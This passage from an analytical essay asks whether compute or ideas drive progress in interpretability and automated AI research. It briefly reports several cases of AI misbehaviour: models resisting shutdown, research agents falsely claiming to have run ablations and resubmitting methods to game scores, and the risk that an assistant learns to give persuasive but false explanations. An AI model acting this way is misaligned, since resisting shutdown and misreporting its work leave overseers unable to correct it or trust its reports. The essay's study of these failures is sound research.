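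Interpretability progress also depends on access to models. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after they received the instruction that had worked on Gemini. Nanda's team could not investigate why because the models are closed, a problem that neither a new idea nor more compute would have solved.

### Algorithms that need scale

Research on AI progress in general can better separate ideas from compute, because language models have a common measure of performance, prediction error. A new training method that reaches the same error with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain. Using historical data, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A later analysis argued that this estimate was perhaps ten times too high, because the models with better algorithms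 also tended to be larger.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of these gains by removing improvements one at a time. In small models, most changes reduced compute by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a total factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding estimates from other studies, the team could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale.

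Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from improvements whose value grows with compute. The team found that LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team also studied how developers divide a training budget between model size and data. A 2020 formula had recommended too little data, and the efficiency lost to this error grew with the budget.

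The team extrapolated its results to 2023 using the growth in training compute of notable models. Its estimates account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting how the budget was divided contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make about 1,300, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else.

An invented example shows how one idea can look like steady progress. Measure compute C in units at which two methods perform equally, and let their errors, above the lowest possible error, be:

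old method: C^(−0.10)

new method: C^(−0.15)

The new method matches the old one with compute C^(2/3), so its gain is C / C^(2/3) = C^(1/3). The gain is 10 when C is 1,000 and 100 when C is a million. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the measured gain would rise by about 60% a year even if nobody invented a new method. A researcher who used the new method as the baseline would measure no progress.

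The evidence is limited because the team trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Some earlier studies found that changing the architecture barely affects how quickly performance improves with scale. The team also had to assume that developers followed the published formulas for dividing their budgets.

If the result holds, it complicates both readings. The transformer was an idea, and no amount of compute would have turned an LSTM into one. But most of its value appeared only when people used far more compute, so the share of progress due to the idea depends on the scale at which we measure it. This does not show that ideas and compute are complements in the strict economic sense, because in the standard two-input formula more compute makes an additional idea more valuable whenever r is below 1, even at values where the inputs are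 good substitutes.

Some interpretability methods, like the transformer, have an advantage that grows with scale. TopK autoencoders gained more than the ReLU design from larger dictionaries, and Matryoshka SAEs' advantage in keeping concepts separate also grew with dictionary size. A laboratory that tested these designs only on small dictionaries would have undervalued them. Other ideas become less useful with scale. The path expansion produces a readable equation for a one-layer model but trillions of terms for a twelve-layer model. Training methods seldom have this problem, because developers want good performance from them at every size, whereas an explanation also has to stay short enough to use.

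The numbers do not apply to interpretability. Gundlach and colleagues can compare two methods because both are meant to reduce the same prediction error. Interpretability has no such target, and the obvious candidate, reconstruction error, left Nanda's team unsure what it had learned. Gundlach's work does offer a caution about small experiments, which can show that an idea works, as the toy models did for superposition, but are a poor guide to how useful the idea will be on a large model.

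## Whether the need for human understanding exempts interpretability

A chess program can win without making sense to anyone, but an explanation that makes sense to nobody seems to have failed. This difference suggests an argument that the bitter lesson does not apply to interpretability:

1. The bitter lesson concerns performance.
2. An explanation succeeds only if a person understands it.
3. The human capacity to understand does not grow with compute.
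4. Interpretability researchers therefore cannot discard human concepts, as chess programmers did.

Sutton's cases fit the first premise. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that an AI system can be capable without anyone understanding its internal mechanisms.

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is too large for one person to read. At one minute each, its 34 million features would take about 283 working years of 2,000 hours, or about 100 years without the features that never activate. A thousand readers could finish the 12 million active features in a few weeks, but each would know only a thousandth of them, and these features form about 72 trillion pairs that might interact.

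This calculation assumes that someone has to read everything. A researcher who wants to know why a model refused one request may need to read about only a few dozen features, if software can find the right ones. Human capacity limits the length of a usable explanation more than the size of the network being explained.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of its internal representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts. An interpretability method might similarly arrive at concepts that people recognise, even if researchers didn't supply them.

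### Rewarding an assistant for being understood

If people have to understand the result, researchers can train for that directly. Steinhardt suggests rewarding an interpretability assistant for how well people perform when they have its answers, with another language model standing in for the people. Human understanding would then define success, as winning does in chess, and the system would learn how to achieve it. Such a system could follow Sutton's recipe even if the first three premises are true.

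Scoring human understanding is much harder than scoring a chess game, where a computer can determine the winner from the rules with almost no computation. At five minutes each, people would need about 42 working years to judge a million training examples, roughly the number used for the activation oracles of 2025. Training on that scale therefore needs a substitute for human judges that learns in much the same way as people do.

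An early experiment shows how the two can differ. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), a teacher network learned to choose examples for a student network, and the researchers then tested its choices on 80 people. Each person saw two examples of a concept, defined by one or two properties, and then decided which of four new images fitted it. Two of the four always did, so guessing would be right half the time. People who saw the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples.

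The people did not learn the concepts as well as the student network had. The researchers thought this was partly because people started with different expectations and, for example, gave too much weight to colour. An assistant trained only on a stand-in for people could likewise learn to write explanations that suit the stand-in better.

Rewarding an assistant for helping people understand a network may also teach it to persuade them. If the reward is people's rating of how well they understand, a simple, confident explanation can score higher than a true but complicated one. Testing whether people can predict what the network will do is safer, but the result still depends on the test cases.

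Take an invented network that approves loans by postcode, with many exceptions. An assistant can explain this truthfully, and readers then misapply the rule in 8% of cases. Or it can claim that the network approves people with high incomes, which is false but easy to apply. The share of the network's decisions that readers predict correctly is:

| How often the two rules agree in the test cases | Readers told the true rule | Readers told the false rule |
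|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 95% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% |

Training on the first set of cases rewards the false explanation, and more training on the same cases would only make the assistant give it more consistently. Somebody has to suspect that income and postcode are correlated and include cases that separate them. Even then, the assistant might do well by giving readers a list of likely answers instead of an explanation.

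With training for comprehension, researchers therefore no longer have to supply the concepts by hand, but they still need insight to design a test that a misleading explanation would fail. Bauer and colleagues had to design such a test when they rewrote the questions for their oracle.

### Explanations that no person reads

One can also reject the premise that a person has to understand the explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which investigates whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation, mentions a pragmatic standard under which explanations only have to help predict or manipulate the network. A program could check whether an explanation meets that standard.

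The physicist Matthew Schwartz goes further and calls the quest to understand AI in human terms "short-sighted and reflective of our anthropocentric bias". He was writing about AI in science, where experiments can often show whether a prediction is correct. Checking is harder in safety, because the failures that worry people may be rare or may never occur during testing.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has worked on explanations for programs, rather than people, to use. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), it proposed the heuristic estimator, a program that takes a question with a numerical answer and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof, the arguments do not have to settle the question. The estimator treats two events as independent unless an argument connects them.

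Suppose an AI system does harm only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 10% of inputs. The default estimate of how often both are active is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If an argument shows that the second neuron is active half the time when the first one is, the estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

Since nobody has to read these arguments, they could be extremely long. ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) considers networks that may have no compact explanation in human terms, and discusses anomaly detection as an application. A monitoring program could flag an output that the usual explanation did not account for, even if nobody could put that explanation into words.

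Removing the human reader does not turn this into a problem that more compute can easily solve. The 2024 paper studied how to combine two arguments about the same quantity, the average product of several correlated random variables with bell-curve distributions and means of zero. For four variables, the answer has three terms:

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

C₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, which measures how they vary together. If one argument supplies the first two terms and another supplies the last two, adding their estimates counts the middle term twice. If the covariances are random with a mean of zero, the best weighted sum gives each argument a weight of 2/3. Calculating that weight requires knowing that the arguments share one term.

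With 20 variables there are more than 654 million terms. An argument can describe an enormous set of them compactly, but the paper proves that counting the terms two such arguments share is "#P-hard", meaning that a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. ARC found a fast way to estimate the overlap by sampling, but only for arguments that do not overlap too strongly. Whether fast approximate merging is always possible remained open. If the work grows exponentially, faster processors can handle only slightly larger problems, so ideas were the scarcer input here even without a human reader.

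People would still need a reason to trust the estimate. They could trust the estimator without reading the arguments, much as mathematicians trust a program to check a proof too long to read. But they would have to understand why the estimator is reliable, and decide what counts as harm and which inputs to consider.

One-sided arguments can also mislead an estimator. For a sum of 100 terms, half +1 and half −1, the default estimate is zero. An arguer who reveals only ten of the positive terms moves the estimate to 10, although everything revealed is true. ARC's 2022 paper explores cases in which such cherry-picking stops estimates from becoming reasonable in any finite time. A machine reader can therefore also be misled by selective evidence, though researchers can at least study its weaknesses mathematically.

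### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can learn new concepts, so their present vocabulary is not a fixed limit on what they can understand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with some of the world's best chess players. They thought interpretability research had tried to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into concepts people already have, with limited success.

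They found new concepts in three steps:

1. **Search for directions.** AlphaZero considers many possible continuations from a position. The team looked for a direction v along which its activations were at least as high in the continuation it preferred (z⁺) as in a worse one (z⁻), so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because the better plan avoided something. They favoured directions that used few neurons.
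2. **Test whether a network can learn the concept.** The team selected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others.
3. **Test for novelty.** They kept a concept if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

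The requirement for a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% passed both. The team did not try to teach the rejected candidates to anyone, so people might still be able to learn them.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

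| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

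Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. When training the student networks, the team had compared positions chosen for a concept with random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped rule this out, but would have taken more of the grandmasters' time.

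The grandmasters also learned from examples, without being given an explanation. The team found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them and could describe them only roughly. A player who chooses the same move as AlphaZero may still be unable to say what the positions have in common. Being able to imitate a model's choices would not be enough to know whether it is safe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that people already understand from those they could understand with the right explanation. The chess results give some support to this distinction and suggest that interpretability can discard existing human concepts as long as people can learn the replacements. But learning just 13 concepts took rare experts hours of work, so this does not solve the problem of reading millions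 of features.

### Whether short explanations exist

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They acknowledge that finding a good explanation may take a lot of computation, but expect that people could understand it given enough time and memory. That condition is hard to meet, because limited time and memory are why human capacity was a problem.

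If minds are irredeemably complex, as Sutton claimed, some faithful explanations of them may be too long for anyone to use. He attributed this complexity to the outside world. A model that can answer questions about millions of people and places has to store facts about them, and a better description of the network does not reduce the number of facts.

A 1,000-word explanation written with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can contain at most about 2 kilobytes of information, because each word can carry at most about 15.6 bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights occupies 2 gigabytes, about a million times as much. Most possible settings of the weights therefore have no complete explanation of that length.

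Trained networks are not typical settings, however. Many different sets of weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and training data contains patterns that a network can store in less space than a list of examples. Explanations can also be short because of what readers already know, as "It adds the last digits separately" is for readers who know arithmetic. Learning a new concept can shorten later explanations in the same way.

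Potts considers the sceptical view that, as systems grow, faithful explanations become too complex for people to use. He answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without giving up. He concedes that current approaches may fall short and treats the objection as a reason to find better ones. His argument is a good reason to keep trying, but complete access to a system does not guarantee that a short description of it exists. Researchers can already read every weight of an open model, and that has not been enough for them to understand it.

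Simon and colleagues say that a guiding belief of mechanistic interpretability is that networks have a human-understandable description. They also point out that researchers do not share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without one, it is hard to prove or disprove that short descriptions exist.

Familiar concepts can also seem simpler than they are. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) studied methods that explain an image classifier's decisions using recognisable concepts. These methods assume the concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain, but the study found that they were often harder. As an invented example, if "bedside lamp" is harder for a network to learn than "bedroom", the network may not recognise bedrooms by their lamps, even though that explanation sounds sensible.

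Sutton thought that general methods could find good approximations of the world's complexity, as long as the methods, rather than the researchers, did the searching. An approximate explanation may be enough for a particular purpose, and the evidence so far suggests that its length depends on the behaviour being explained. A person can follow the main steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, but attribution graphs for other prompts often have hundreds of nodes even after pruning.

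When no short explanation is faithful, the need for human understanding does not make human concepts more accurate. Researchers would have to choose between an explanation that people can read but that omits something important and a fuller one that only a machine can use. The exemption argument therefore limits the form of explanations for people, but it does not show that researchers must find them by hand.

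### Using interpretability to improve models

The sceptics' version of the bitter lesson is a separate claim, that models improved through interpretability will eventually perform worse than models with more compute. Because this claim is about performance, it could be true whether or not people can understand the explanations.

Potts's reply relies on the research that improved how transformers keep track of word order. But he describes that research as interpretability "in a broad sense", and his definition also covers informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, so almost any careful study of a network would count. His example shows that analysis can lead to scalable designs, but it gives little evidence about mechanistic interpretability in particular.

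A company that develops interpretability tools gave another reply in 2026. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using these tools during training to control what a model learns from each example. Suppose a model trains on text that solves simple arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. It will get better at arithmetic, but it will also learn to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates a score for each feature i in a sparse autoencoder:

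sᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which describes how the training loss would change if the residual stream changed slightly. The scores show which features the example would affect. An algorithm could then keep the changes related to arithmetic and reject those related to pirates. Simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model still learns the style in another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms can avoid this problem.

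Goodfire claims this puts it on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson", because it adds computation to backpropagation, the general procedure for working out how each weight should change, and does not write human heuristics into the model. This is a reasonable reading of Sutton, because his examples concerned human knowledge of how to reach a goal, whereas deciding that a model should not talk like a pirate is a choice of goal. Goodfire also imagines a language model making these choices according to written principles, in which case no person would have to read the feature labels during training.

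The claim that the approach will outperform ordinary scaling has less support. Goodfire acknowledges that its current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours and that other methods could solve the pirate example. It expects a much better return on additional compute, but the essay does not compare Goodfire's approach with ordinary training at equal compute. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this claim, since it was founded to develop and apply interpretability.

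## Whether compute can now supply the ideas

AI companies want language models to do research, not just serve as its subject. If they succeed, a laboratory could get ideas by renting more processors, and the contrast between insight and compute would weaken. How far this has happened by late 2026 depends on the kind of work:

| Task | Example from interpretability |
|---|---|
| Running experiments | Repeating an ablation on 12 models |
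| Searching among known methods | Trying existing autoencoder designs at many settings |
| Proposing a better method | Adding the nested loss of Matryoshka SAEs |
| Proposing a new concept | Explaining polysemantic neurons by superposition |

The boundaries are blurred. TopK autoencoders, for example, were an old design that somebody applied to a new problem.

### Ten failures and a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

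1. Other agents reviewed the literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Each research agent chose a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to a monitor.
3. It trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

Each benchmark's score is the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that training closes. The program combines these scores with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve on every benchmark. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

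The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the highest score among about 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest score would be about five points above that method's true performance.

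The agents mostly searched among known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier work. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that such ideas were not scarce. But all the agents could draw on published ideas. In a single trial without the literature review, the score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

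There is some evidence of better methods too. When a language model rejected proposals that were not novel enough, the agents' winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas. In a broader test of behaviour, the novel method for reducing power seeking did much better than the agents' usual one, but the one for sycophancy did worse. People still defined the failures and chose the benchmarks, so the agents did not have to decide what the problem was.

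### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the structure and control of a language model's personas, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike what it was built to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

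The agents fixed faulty processor setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to repair a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no internal signal would help, a conclusion the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Automated reviewers identified many of the flaws, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

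Neither agent used even half of its model-usage budget, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped. They lacked the judgement to tell a failed idea from a poor test of a good one. They still produced small findings that interested the authors. For example, training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the failure was not limited to one model.

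The main experiments in both studies used the same model, so the model's general ability cannot explain why one study succeeded and the other failed. The most obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a numerical score to improve. But the tasks and supporting software also differed, so the comparison does not prove that the score was decisive.

### Agents that explain circuits

Software could do parts of interpretability research before agents arrived. Since 2023, algorithms have located circuits by removing connections that barely affect a model's output. People have still done most of the work of explaining what the remaining parts do.

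In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain them. The agent designed its own experiments, using the logit lens, attention patterns and activation changes about 14 times per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and one chance to answer.

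The matches are also hard to interpret. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads of the indirect object identification circuit from memory, though it never mentioned this during the analysis. The team therefore mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence, but memory may have helped when the proportion was lower. The published answers were not always reliable. One head labelled a "previous-token head" attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

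Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the memorisation problem by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, tests the proposal by changing activations, and tries again if the proposal fails.

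The best result was 79% accuracy in assigning 163 components to five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best descriptions of what whole circuits do were right 83% of the time. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Failures more often came later, from incomplete tests, faulty code or hypotheses the agent never resolved. On an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components, although it might have seen the published analysis in training.

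Other agents also choose what to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that selects candidate features from scratch and refines their explanations. This is closer to discovery, but finding another feature is different from proposing that researchers look for features instead of neurons.

### New concepts from old literature

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that current AI systems can supply predictions and candidate hypotheses but do not organise what they learn into reusable explanations. It cites a study by Vafa and colleagues in which models accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's mechanics. If the paper is right, better prediction alone will not reliably produce new concepts. The argument is weaker for an agent that can write down a theory, test it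 and revise it.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly followed the dominant literature. An agent that did this in 2020 might have kept improving descriptions of neurons and never investigated whether neurons were the right unit.

Several advances in interpretability came from old ideas that people had not thought to apply. Sparse coding dated from the 1990s, and earlier papers by other researchers contained most of the algebra used in the 2021 transformer framework. An agent that can read several fields at once may be good at finding such connections. It would still need to recognise which of many possible connections solves a problem, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were poor at this kind of judgement.

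### How far compute can replace researchers

Automating some research tasks may make the remaining ones a bottleneck. Tadepalli models research tasks as complements, so a shortage of work on one task limits the value of work on the others. Suppose a project needs one month for each of the four tasks in the table above. If agents do every task instantly except finding the concept, the project still takes a month, so research is at most four times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that require people can also shrink as AI improves.

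Agents also need compute for their experiments. Whether more labour could make up for a shortage of compute is uncertain, because the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu conflict. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the larger of the two standard errors they report:

| What they counted as compute | Elasticity of substitution | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
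| Experiments near the largest models' scale | −0.10 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

An elasticity of substitution above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, and one below 1 means they are complements. The second estimate is negative, which the model does not allow, so Whitfill and Wu read it as roughly zero. The first estimate's range lies entirely above 1 and the second's entirely below it, so statistical error alone is unlikely to explain the conflict, although the ranges are rough because there is so little data.

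The conflict arises because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies used more compute per employee as it became cheaper, which suggests that compute can substitute for people. But they also shifted their spending towards compute even as these large experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead.

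Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive. (This is not the Cunningham of the 2023 autoencoder paper.) They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Managers of interpretability teams could answer the same questions.

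They also estimated whether progress in AI could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their threshold depends on two rough figures:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- A standard index of AI capabilities rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency increases by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

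Acceleration then requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, but say it has been rising. At 9%, the feedback strength is 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59, below the 1 needed for acceleration. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

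Companies are already using more compute as research labour. The same paper quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. None of these estimates applies directly to interpretability, which has no index of progress comparable to the one for AI capabilities.

### Cheap experiments, uncertain answers

Interpretability may be harder to automate than tasks such as reducing sycophancy because it lacks a reliable score. An agent could try hundreds of autoencoders to lower the reconstruction error and still learn little about the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda warns that researchers can very easily fool themselves without an objective task. More compute can increase this risk by letting an agent test more wrong explanations. If it tests 1,000 and each has a 1% chance of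 passing, about ten will pass.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger for alignment research. Many of its tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then trust an unsafe model, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

Chenhao Tan argues for automation in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calling the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some compute, and researchers can test many claims by changing the network. Several of the field's decisive experiments support his point about compute, since they needed only a laptop or a single processor. Researchers can also rerun the same network as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a living animal.

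Easy-to-run experiments help researchers reject bad explanations, but only if someone designs the right test. Suppose removing an attention head stops a model from predicting "Bob" after "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The head might copy names, or it might copy whatever follows "and". Repeating the ablation a thousand times on this prompt would not distinguish these explanations, but trying it on a prompt without "and" might. Khan and colleagues found that agents often had trouble designing such tests.

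Agents also misreport or manipulate tests. The summary of Tan's talk describes agents that claimed to have performed ablations when their code showed they had not. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Who checks a machine's concept

People cannot carefully check thousands of proposals. Chen and colleagues made the job easier by requiring agents to explain each method before seeing its results, so the agents could not invent a reason afterwards. Someone still has to read the explanations and decide which methods to test further.

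Other language models can read faster, but their judgement is hard to check. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. Since both papers were poor, this does not show whether it would have recognised a good one. A reviewer may also share the agent's knowledge and mistakes. The model that judged Haklay and colleagues' agent, like the agent itself, showed signs of having memorised one of the published circuits.

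Some tests check an explanation against the network itself. To test whether heads grouped together do the same job, Haklay and colleagues swapped the matrices that determine where two heads attend and, separately, those that determine what the heads copy. If the heads are interchangeable, the model's output should barely change. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping for indirect object identification in GPT-2 scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random ones averaged −0.28.

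This test needs no human judge, but it checks only how the heads are grouped, not the description of what they do. It also depends on attention heads being the right units and divides them according to the 2021 framework, so a machine that proposed a different unit would need another test.

Sometimes the right test depends on a concept that nobody has thought of yet. The decisive ablations of induction heads, for example, depended on the concept of function vectors. So an agent's new concept could pass every available test and still be wrong.

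Researchers could test such a concept as they tested superposition. They could build toy networks where they already know the right answer, or test a prediction that existing evidence seems to contradict, as Neel Nanda did when he found linear features in the Othello model. Agents could run these tests with few resources and might eventually design them. Until they can do so reliably, generating concepts faster would leave people with a growing backlog of ideas to check.
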